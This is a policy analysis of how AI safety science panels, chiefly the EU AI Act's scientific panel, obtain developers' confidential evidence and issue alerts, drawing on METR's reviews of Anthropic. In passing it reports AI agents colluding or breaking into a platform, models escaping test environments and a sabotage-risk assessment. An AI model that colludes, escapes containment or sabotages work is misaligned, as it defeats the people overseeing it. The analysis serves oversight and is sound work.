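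Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one adviser. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. The advisers gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio (2026), and the writers had full discretion over the content. After publication, the advisers' duties include sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

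This arrangement lets governments point out errors without giving them a veto. It differs from both panels, whose members write the findings themselves. But nominated advisers may still influence a text through their comments, and readers cannot easily tell how much.

It would be a mistake to treat the UN panel's report as separate confirmation of this one. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel relied on the safety report for several of its main points, including the lack of independent testing. (It appears twice in the UN panel's reference list, as numbers 10 and 21.)

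### Where identification fails

AI advances faster than panels publish. The UN panel's report includes figures only up to May 2026. It gives the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, as 45 percent, up from 8 percent 16 months earlier. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 74.2 percent with access to tools. The scores may not be strictly comparable because of the tools, but a government relying on the July report would already have been out of date. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI research institute that Bengio founded.

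Shorter publications help panels keep up with AI. The safety report's team issues "key updates" between editions, as AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes. The UN panel can publish thematic briefs, and did so after AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But the underlying research can also be slow. Bengio pointed out at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, by which time the models have changed. He and his colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments risk either acting on weak evidence or waiting for solid evidence until it is too late to act.

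Some risks arise only when many AI systems interact. The United Nations panel warned that AI agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and that tests of a single agent cannot detect this. For example, models from three companies could each pass their own developer's tests and still contribute to the same cyberattack on a hospital, with one finding a flaw, another writing the attack and the third sending convincing emails to staff.

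The EU's rules are poorly suited to risks that arise from several developers' models in combination, because a warning about a concrete risk has to concern a particular model. The panel could still describe the combined risk in an ordinary opinion to the AI Office, but it would need evidence from several developers, and the AI Office might find no single company to hold responsible.

The need for agreement among members can also keep dangers out of a report. Ressa called the UN report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that with 40 scientists from different backgrounds, the text moves towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The findings that remain are hard to dismiss, but when a report doesn't mention a danger, readers cannot tell whether the members saw no evidence for it or could not agree about the evidence they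 saw.

The effect of seeking consensus is easy to exaggerate, since the same members agreed to write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Consensus is more likely to remove detail, such as how probable the worst cases are and how many members worry about them. The UN panel sees documenting disagreement as part of its mandate, but its first report gives only a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and doesn't record who disagreed about what. Publishing minority views, or the range of members' estimates, would give governments more information without requiring members to compromise. The EU panel has less reason to be vague, because it can issue a warning by simple majority.

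The hardest problem to fix is that developers hold much of the evidence. The UN panel's account of cyber capabilities cited, among other sources, an announcement by Anthropic, which built the Mythos model, and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which had used it. Mozilla could confirm the flaws in its own browser, so the evidence is better than a company's word alone, but Anthropic still chose what to announce. The panel also cited a 2026 study that measured how well AI agents carry out multi-step cyberattacks, but only as an example of a better way to test models.

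A more complete assessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks would need records that developers rarely publish in full. These include how often users try to get a model's help with an attack, how often its safeguards stop them, and what the model did in tests that the developer chose not to report.

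## How developers' secrets are protected and what outsiders can check

The EU panel can seek documents or information that a developer keeps private by submitting a request for assistance, which asks the European Commission to demand them. Under Article 91(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "may" do so after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel (European Commission, *Article 91*). The few panel members who read the developer's answer must keep it secret, so other scientists may find it hard to check any conclusion that rests on it.

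### How a document reaches the panel

Suppose that a developer tests whether its newest model can break into a copy of a hospital's network without human help. It publishes one sentence about the test, saying that the results were acceptable. A panel member working on cyber risk wants to read the full report. Article 91 and the European Commission's regulation of March 2025 lay down the steps, and the request can fail at any of them:

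| Step | Who decides | What can stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a rapporteur for the task | Commission | It appoints nobody |
| Authorise the rapporteur to ask for the report | Panel members | Fewer than 20 of the 60 agree |
| Assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate | AI Office | It finds that the panel can manage without the report, or that the request is too broad |
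| Send a formal demand to the developer | Commission | It chooses not to |
| Supply the report | Developer | It sends an incomplete or misleading version and risks a fine |
| Open the report to the rapporteur and two contributors | AI Office | It foresees a leak or another security problem |

The AI Office's assessment may be the hardest step, because the rapporteur has to show that a refusal "will prevent" them from carrying out their task. There is plenty of public research on AI and cyberattacks, so an official could reply that the rapporteur can still write an opinion, though a worse one. The rapporteur must also justify the amount and detail of the material requested. The Office would probably accept a request for the hospital report and the success rate of each attack, but reject one for every transcript and the model's training methods.

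Because the developer mentioned the test, the rapporteur can ask for it specifically. Otherwise, the rapporteur could only have asked for a category of documents, such as all tests of unaided cyberattacks since January, and a broader request is harder to defend as proportionate. A better starting point might be the documentation that the AI Act requires developers to write, which the Commission can demand under Article 91(1).

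The AI Office has two weeks to process a request, starting when the request is complete. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the rapporteur has provided it. The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to write to the developer, and the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Commission's letter then sets the developer's deadline. A panel concerned about a newly released model could therefore wait much longer than two weeks.

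Before seeing the report, the rapporteur must declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it safe. Their access expires, but they can ask for an extension. At least 17 of the 20 members who authorised the request will never see the report. If the task leads to a warning, most of the members voting on it will have to trust the up to three colleagues who have seen the report.

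Article 91(3) of the Act refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", which is about selecting members, whereas the regulation correctly cites Article 68(3). This looks like a drafting error, but it was still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and a developer could try to use it to delay a request.

It is easier for members to suggest questions for the AI Office's own requests to developers, because this needs neither a rapporteur nor 20 supporters. Members had done this in two cases by November 2026. But the regulation guarantees access only to information that the Commission obtained through a request for assistance, so members might not see the answers to questions they suggest.

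### Inquiries that members start themselves

Read literally, Article 15(2) of the regulation leaves members who start their own inquiry without developers' documents until the Commission gives them a rapporteur.

Good arguments support a broader reading. Article 91(3) of the EU AI Act gives the panel as a whole the right to ask, and the Act ranks above the regulation. Recital 163 also links this right to the panel's warnings, which are the work members are most likely to begin themselves.

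These arguments suggest that the Commission should appoint a rapporteur when members ask for one, but members still cannot act without it. The panel's rules of procedure could at least say how members ask for a rapporteur, but the secretariat would have to agree to those rules. For work that members start, the regulation guarantees a rapporteur only after the AI Office has decided to act on a warning and needs advice on the measures. By then the panel no longer needs the documents to decide whether to issue the warning.

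Until the Commission appoints someone, members have to find their own evidence. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows a warning to include "information gathered on its own initiative". In the hospital case, members could test the public version of the model, interview security firms or hold a hearing. Other scientists could check this evidence much more easily than a confidential report, but it would not reveal what the developer's own test had found.

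### What the panel may publish

Under Article 12 of the regulation, the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions "without undue delay", with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not define those interests or say whether the secretariat must remove the exempt parts and publish the rest. A cautious official could therefore withhold an entire opinion because of one paragraph.

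The secretariat does not have to publish requests for assistance. The AI Office must explain a refusal to the panel and regularly report its decisions to the AI Board, but no rule requires anyone to tell the public. If the office refused the request for the hospital report, readers of the panel's opinion might never learn that the panel had asked.

Under Article 13, members may not disclose confidential information from their work. They sign a declaration to this effect, and the EU's rules on professional secrecy still bind them after their term ends.

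The AI Act has a more general secrecy rule for everyone who applies it. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, protects trade secrets, confidential business information, source code and the effective implementation of the Act. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but if another scientist later disputes the panel's finding, the data behind it may be gone.

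Article 78 makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, but Article 13 of the panel's regulation does not. A member who found a serious danger in a developer's files, and believed that the AI Office was ignoring it, would take a considerable legal risk by going to the press. It would be safer to persuade other members to support a formal warning.

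A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but in practice favours trade secrecy over regulators' access. That criticism applies to the "strictly necessary" limit. But most of the obstacles the panel faces are in the Commission's own regulation, which the Commission could change without amending the Act.

Secrecy also protects panel members from developers. A company facing a fine has the right to ask for the European Commission's file on its case, but the Commission's regulation of July 2026 excludes the panel's confidential information, correspondence and internal documents. Members can therefore argue frankly about whether a model is dangerous without the company's lawyers later quoting their doubts. However, the developer, which knows the model best, cannot correct mistakes in reasoning it has not seen.

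The exclusion has limits, because the Commission must give the developer every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, except for other parties' secrets. The Commission may also disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. It would struggle to base a fine on a panel opinion that the developer had never read.

### Which secrets deserve protection

The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists intellectual property, trade secrets, and public and national security among the interests to protect. The reasons for secrecy and the harm it does to the public vary considerably with the kind of material.

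Trade secrets include training methods and the amount of computation used to build a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company cannot share publicly. Keeping such information secret is justified because disclosure to a rival cannot be undone. This secrecy rarely conflicts with assessing a risk. For example, judging how dangerous the hospital test was requires the success rate, not the training method. The conflict is much sharper when the risk is that AI is speeding up AI research, because the evidence is largely about how a company does its research, which its competitors would like to know.

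Security details include how a company guards its model's weights, which attacks its monitoring misses and which software flaws remain unfixed. Secrecy about these details is clearly justified, but usually only until the company has fixed the weakness. After that, publication mostly helps others avoid the same mistake.

The case for secrecy is strongest for dangerous knowledge, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen. Nobody can withdraw them after publication, and even sharing them with all 60 panel members would be hard to justify. But a panel can still report what it found, for example that people with no training completed most of a laboratory procedure with the model's help, without naming the procedure.

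Embarrassing results have no comparable claim to protection. Under the trade secrets directive, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret. If a bad safety result qualified because customers would leave if they heard about it, as a developer might argue, any company could hide any defect on the same grounds. But bad results often appear in the same documents as real secrets. An official who removes a page to protect a training method may also remove an unwelcome result, and readers cannot tell which was the reason.

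### What METR could tell readers about Anthropic

The best public evidence on how this works comes from outside the EU's system. METR, a Californian non-profit, tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. In 2026 it published several reviews of Anthropic, with somewhat different access for each.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (spring 2026), an early outside review, served readers fairly well. Anthropic showed METR its full report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version of the report omitted five passages. METR judged that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information from one passage could safely be released. The review also disclosed facts METR had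 learned only in private, including that Anthropic's scan for bad incentives had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments used to train the model.

Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to a survey question as a negative one. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it based this view partly on its own tests, and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

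In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They saw only the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples Anthropic left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An unredacted review can therefore still depend on evidence the public has not seen.

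METR's largest assessment, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

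METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI.

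METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers got the conclusions without it. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it protects Anthropic from competitors and, if rapid AI progress is itself dangerous, also serves the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

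METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission, but readers still cannot form their own view. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another scientist might have attributed 50 percent of the acceleration to AI after seeing the same material, and readers cannot tell how reasonable that would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported METR's finding that no bottleneck would obviously stop further acceleration, and regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on this point.

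METR published a second document the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which gives a rare view of what readers had been missing. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

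The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's uncertainty about it, so readers of the public report had reason to be more confident than Anthropic was. The omitted words would not have helped a competitor build a model.

On 4 December Anthropic refused to give the unredacted assessment to a committee of the British House of Commons. In the company's letter to the committee's chair, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) argued that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

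Anthropic has a reasonable case. It let METR in voluntarily, and by October it had given six METR employees company equipment and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. If every such arrangement led to demands for full publication, companies might stop making them, or write less down in the first place. But a voluntary arrangement also leaves the company in charge of what the public sees. A request from the EU panel would work differently:

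| | METR's October review | METR's November assessment | EU panel's request for assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Anthropic | Anthropic | AI Office and Commission |
| What the experts see | One internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Documents or information that the Commission demands |
| Who can cut the published text | Anthropic, which could also block it | Anthropic | The panel's secretariat |

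METR's access in November was probably deeper than a request for documents would provide, because its staff could also talk to the people who wrote what they read. The panel's advantage is that the developer cannot veto its opinions. The size of that advantage depends on the secretariat, which may be more cautious than a company if it fears a lawsuit over trade secrets.

### Ways to let outsiders check more

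Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that experts should publish their evidence as well as their verdict. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, says companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. In Cotra's view, publishing evidence also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress. It lets readers judge the evaluators too, so a developer gains less from choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything, and notes that METR withheld its prompts and code in one investigation.

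The argument about judging the evaluators applies especially to the EU panel, where perhaps only three members read the evidence.

Uuk made the most modest proposal in April 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's comments on the draft of the July regulation. It would require the Commission to publish a summary of its findings, with trade secrets removed, after each model evaluation. It would also let civil society groups, independent researchers and affected businesses submit evidence during enforcement proceedings, as interested third parties already can in EU competition cases. The final regulation does not require the Commission to publish such summaries.

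The same idea would suit the panel's opinions. In the hospital case, the panel could publish a useful summary by reporting that the model reached patient records in 7 of 50 attempts with its safeguards on, without explaining how. Writing the summary would take staff time, and the developer might dispute every line. A precise figure could also show criminals which model to choose. But a summary that is too vague would only repeat the developer's original claim that the results were acceptable.

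The secretariat could also give a reason for each redaction. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission's July regulation already lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a short public description of each redacted piece. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. These powers do not cover the panel's ordinary opinions, but the secretariat could adopt the same practice for them.

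METR's spring review offers a ready-made set of questions for such a practice:

- What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Does the stated reason fit what it removed?
- Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- Does the missing material affect any disagreement between the reviewers and the company?

METR corrected the labels on redactions as well as judging their substance. It found that one passage marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. In November, METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away the secret. Even then, reviewers can say whether the missing material mattered. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing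 else that was important to the conclusions.

A secure reading room would go further by letting other scientists see the evidence itself. The July regulation allows something similar for developers' defence. A company facing a fine can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the Commission's unredacted file, if necessary at the Commission's premises. They cannot be employees of the company or pass on what they read, and they must report if they join the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. The Commission could offer similar terms to a few scientists who had no part in the panel's work and ask them whether the evidence supports the panel's opinion.

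Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and the Commission would need staff to supervise the reading room. The scientists could also say little about why they agreed or disagreed. The public would still have no evidence to examine and would have to take the second opinion on trust. A second opinion of this kind is worth having mainly when the first came from only three people.

Giving vetted researchers access to the data would let more people do original work with it. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers approved by a national regulator obtain internal data from very large online platforms to study the platforms' risks to society. A similar scheme for AI could let academics study records of safety tests, or of how often users seek help with cyberattacks, and publish their findings. This remedy would also take the most work, because someone would have to check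 each applicant's funding and security, remove personal data from users' conversations, and review papers for secrets before publication. It would probably need new legislation too, whereas the secretariat could start explaining its redactions under the present rules.

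## How a panel's warning leads to action

The EU panel's strongest tool is a qualified alert, which has no equivalent at the UN panel. After an alert, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers over a developer, although it may decide to do nothing.

No alert had become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's second meeting, published on 25 November, mentions none. One could have been issued without the public knowing, because the list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish does not mention alerts. The Commission had expected to need alerts much sooner. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models in the year before it gained its enforcement powers, but the panel did not exist for most of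 that year.

### What an alert can be about

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class in Article 51.

The Act does not define "concrete identifiable risk". Presumably members have to name the model, describe how it could cause harm and show that the harm would matter across the EU. A finding that one model can break into software that hospitals use in a dozen countries would probably be enough, while a finding that AI agents are getting better at cyberattacks would be too general.

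The panel's alerts do not seem to be limited to the most advanced models, although the title of Article 90 refers to "systemic risks". *Article 52* lets the European Commission put a model in the systemic-risk class after an alert about a concrete risk. This makes sense only if the model was outside the class when the panel issued the alert.

It is less clear whether an alert can concern an unreleased model, since the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development. The question became practical in October 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and a developer could object to an alert on the same grounds.

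According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, alerts about classification should supplement the AI Office's own monitoring by making the Office aware of models that may belong in the systemic-risk class. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact capabilities condition, or of learning that they will meet it, but some may not.

Suppose a developer has not notified the Commission, but mentions in a talk that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 20 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run used 40 percent of that capacity, the total was about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If the run used 25 percent, the total was about 8.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The panel could not prove that the model belonged in the class, but it would have reason to suspect it, and the Commission could then demand the real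 figure.

The alert must give a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves. Article 90 does not require them to estimate a probability or propose a mitigation.

### From a draft to a decision

In this invented case, panel members raise an alert about a model that is already on the market:

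| Date in 2027 | What happens | AI Office's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Two members find that the model can break into copies of a hospital's network. They start to draft an alert | None yet |
| 24 February | They send the draft to all 60 members | None yet |
| 1 March | 33 members vote for the alert, 9 vote against and 18 do not vote | None yet |
| 2 March | The panel sends the alert through the AI Office's secure interface | 16 March |
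| 12 March | The AI Office asks for the complete records of the tests | Suspended |
| 2 April | The members supply the records | 16 April |
| 15 April | The AI Office decides to seek documents from the developer and informs the AI Board | Met |
| 19 April | The Commission sends its demand to the developer | None |

An alert needs a majority of all the members, or 31 of the 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If only 40 members voted, 30 of them in favour, the alert would fail despite three-to-one support. The panel's rules of procedure may reduce this effect, because the European Commission's regulation of March 2025 allows them to include a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless members object. But officials could more easily dismiss an alert that passed because most members did not respond.

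A question from the office, like a request for documents, suspends its deadline until members answer. The office had four days left on 12 March, but its two weeks started over when the records arrived on 2 April, so it decided 44 days after the panel first sent the alert. The regulation doesn't limit how many times the office can ask.

These requests are often reasonable, because the office's small evaluation unit cannot check a claim about a model without knowing how members tested it. Members could avoid much of the delay by attaching their test records, prompts and settings to the first version.

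It would also help them to agree beforehand on who answers the office's questions. Under the regulation, the office sends these to "the requesting member", which fits a rapporteur asking for documents but not an alert from the whole panel. The secure interface must allow the panel to correct, modify and withdraw alerts, but the regulation doesn't specify who may do this or whether a significant change needs another vote. The panel can settle both points in its rules of procedure, if the secretariat agrees.

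A decision to act may lead only to a letter. The Commission can take stronger steps, up to withdrawing the model from the market according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, but the regulation sets no deadline for any of them. In the invented case, hospitals could still be waiting for protection in the summer. Once the office decides to act, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures, so members keep some influence over what follows.

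The Commission could have taken all these steps without an alert, so an alert adds little to its legal powers. But it gives officials a deadline and makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them.

### When the AI Office closes an alert

If the AI Office decides not to use any of its powers, it must close the alert, but it doesn't have to give a reason. The same regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses to obtain documents for the panel or turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. The difference is odd, because closing a warning about a dangerous model is at least as serious as either of those decisions.

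The AI Board may not hear of an alert that the office closes either. The regulation requires the office to inform the Board before it takes measures and to report regularly on the panel's requests for documents, but it doesn't require the office to tell the Board about alerts it closes. A majority of the panel could warn of a danger to hospitals across the EU without the governments represented on the Board finding out. The panel's chair might raise the matter informally, since leaders of the panel attended the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Uuk. How much the chair could tell the Board would depend on confidentiality rules.

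The office can have good reasons for closing an alert. The members may have made a mistake in their tests, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the office may already be investigating it and see no need for a new measure. But unless the office explains its decision, members cannot tell whether to drop the matter, look for better evidence or trust that someone is dealing with it. The regulation provides no appeal. It does not forbid members from sending another alert, but they would have to guess what the first one lacked.

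Two organisations asked for more openness when the Commission consulted on its draft in November 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed a public summary of each decision on an alert, with trade secrets protected, partly so that businesses building on a model could plan for stricter rules. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) recommended that the office decide on the panel's requests within a fixed time and publish its decisions with reasons. The final regulation includes the time limit but does not require the office to publish its decisions.

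Publishing every closure at once would be unfair to some developers, who could lose customers because of a suspicion that officials had already found baseless. A published description of an unfixed weakness could also help attackers. Removing the model's name would only partly help, because so few companies build the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one was meant.

Under the current rules, the office could avoid these objections by giving the panel and the Board its reasons for closing an alert in confidence. It could also publish a yearly count of the alerts it received and closed, and how long each took. It could release its reasons publicly later, once the developer had fixed the problem or the office had ruled it out. These steps would mainly take officials' time, though officials should already have worked out their reasons before closing an alert.

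### Voting on evidence that most members cannot read

In the invented case, all 60 members can study the tests before they vote, because two of them ran the tests on a public model. The vote means much less when the evidence comes from a developer's confidential documents. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read these, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from members who have not seen them.

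The regulation doesn't specify how much the three may tell their colleagues. A careful rapporteur might say only that the documents support the alert. Members who dislike voting on evidence they haven't seen would then probably abstain, which counts against the alert, while others would approve it because they trust the rapporteur. A large majority could therefore reflect the rapporteur's reputation more than the strength of the evidence, and a less well-known scientist with the same documents might fail to get 31 votes.

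Scientists normally rely on their colleagues' work, and few of the 60 members could check a specialist's work on biological weapons even with full access. But specialists usually show their evidence to other specialists, and on this panel the only other member who can judge the evidence from a cyberattack test might be among the 57 who cannot read it.

The problem is smaller than it appears, for two reasons. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so members can often base an alert on public evidence and leave the AI Office to obtain the developer's records. When an alert does rest on confidential documents, the office already has them, because the Commission obtained them for the panel. A rapporteur who notices something alarming can also tell officials the same day, without a vote.

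A formal alert then matters mostly when officials have read the same documents as the panel and either disagree with it or have not acted. In those cases the panel most needs a convincing majority, but the office has the least reason to help it get one.

In its submission, ICCL proposed the most direct remedy. It asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on requests for documents, arguing that the panel should get the information it needs because professional secrecy already binds its members. The Commission kept the references. Letting all 60 members read everything would increase the risk of a leak. A compromise would be to open the documents to several more members with the right expertise before a vote, and have them report separately on whether they agree. This would require amending the regulation.

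Under the present rules, the three could write a short summary for the other members and ask the office to clear it. They could set out what the developer tested, roughly how often the model succeeded, and what evidence would have changed their minds. They should also record any disagreement among themselves. The other members would still have to trust the three, but they could at least question the reasoning.

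### How many votes an alert should need

A recital of the regulation justifies the majority rule by the "possible implications of a qualified alert" for the developer. An alert can start an investigation that takes up a company's time and money, and a leak could frighten its customers and investors. If a few members could issue an alert on their own, they could do this damage in the whole panel's name because of a grievance or a pet theory.

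The Commission's draft had required a qualified majority, which is a larger share of the votes than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute objected that an alert doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, and that a high threshold could lead to deadlock while the AI market moved on. The final regulation requires "at least a simple majority". The panel may add more specific procedures in its own rules, but it cannot set the threshold below 31 votes.

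The rules could go further and let 20 members issue an alert, the same number who can already authorise a request for a developer's documents. A mistaken alert would usually do limited harm, because it goes to the AI Office confidentially and the office checks it before anything happens to the company. Missing a warning about a model that can shut down hospitals could do far more harm. Members who are busy or have not read the evidence would also no longer block an alert by not voting.

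But each alert would carry less weight if 40 members had declined to support it. Officials might come to treat alerts as the opinion of a faction, and they would have to process more of them, each within two weeks. The lower threshold would also make publishing alerts riskier, since a mistaken alert does more harm to a company once the company is publicly named.

Requiring the office to explain why it closes alerts looks like the better first reform. It would improve every alert, including those with overwhelming support, and would show whether the threshold is a problem. The case for lowering the threshold to 20 would be strong if members repeatedly fell just short of 31 votes on warnings that later proved right, but there is no record of this yet.

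### A biological model outside the class

The protein model ESM3 is a useful test case for what an alert about classification could achieve. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3's developer should have to assess and reduce the risk that someone uses the model to make a biological weapon. Users give the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest, which lets them design new proteins and test thousands of variants on a computer. Anyone can download the smallest of its three versions, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). The two larger versions are available only through the developer's own service, which filters requests for safety.

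The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. Small improvements at several steps can combine into a large one. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of success at each of seven independent steps, the chance of completing all seven would be about 0.8 percent. Raising the chance at four of the steps to 70 percent would increase the overall chance to about 3 percent, nearly four times as high.

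These percentages are invented, and the paper's own ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation that nobody has checked by experiment. The paper also notes that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger, and that its model of an attack greatly simplifies obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access.

The first obstacle is legal, because only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class. Under the Commission's guidelines, the indicative test for a general-purpose model is that it used more than 10²³ operations in training and can generate language. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet this test. The Commission's reason for requiring language is that it allows models to communicate, store knowledge and reason across a uniquely wide range of tasks. The guidelines exclude models built only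 for chess or the weather.

The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, though there are arguments to the contrary. A recital of the Act treats models as general enough if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data in a particular way. The Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had biological models in mind. The guidelines are also not binding, and they call for a case-by-case assessment.

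The paper's figures for computation need correcting before anyone uses them in an alert. It attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens (small units of data). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.5 × 10²¹ for a model of that size. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the version that anyone can download is well below even the 10²³ operations in the guidelines, and the largest version, which exceeds that figure, has safety filters.

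An alert about ESM3 would require the AI Office to decide within two weeks whether to look into it, and panel members could supply evidence on how many distinct tasks the model performs. But the office could close the alert by deciding that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, without considering the biological danger, and would not have to explain its decision to anyone.

If the Commission designated ESM3, its developer would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) summarises these duties. The model would also appear on a public list. After six months, the company could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons. Designation would not recall the copies of the small version that people have already downloaded, so most of the benefit would come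 from covering the larger versions and their successors.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert about classification, even though the purpose of the second kind of alert is classification. This gap should rarely matter, because Article 51 refers to alerts without this limit and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. If panel members had evidence of a concrete risk, they could still cite both grounds to avoid an argument with the developer's lawyers.

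For ESM3, that evidence is thin. The panel would probably do better to advise the Commission to revise its guidelines, which the paper also recommends. The Commission could do this without new legislation, and the change would cover both ESM3 and other biological models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold.

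## How mandated experts evaluate models and work with the panel

The AI Office may still be unsure what a model can do after receiving a warning from the EU panel or reading the developer's documents. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the office to test the model, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. These mandated experts, some of whom may be panel members, can have much more access to a model than the panel can.

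### When the Commission may test a model

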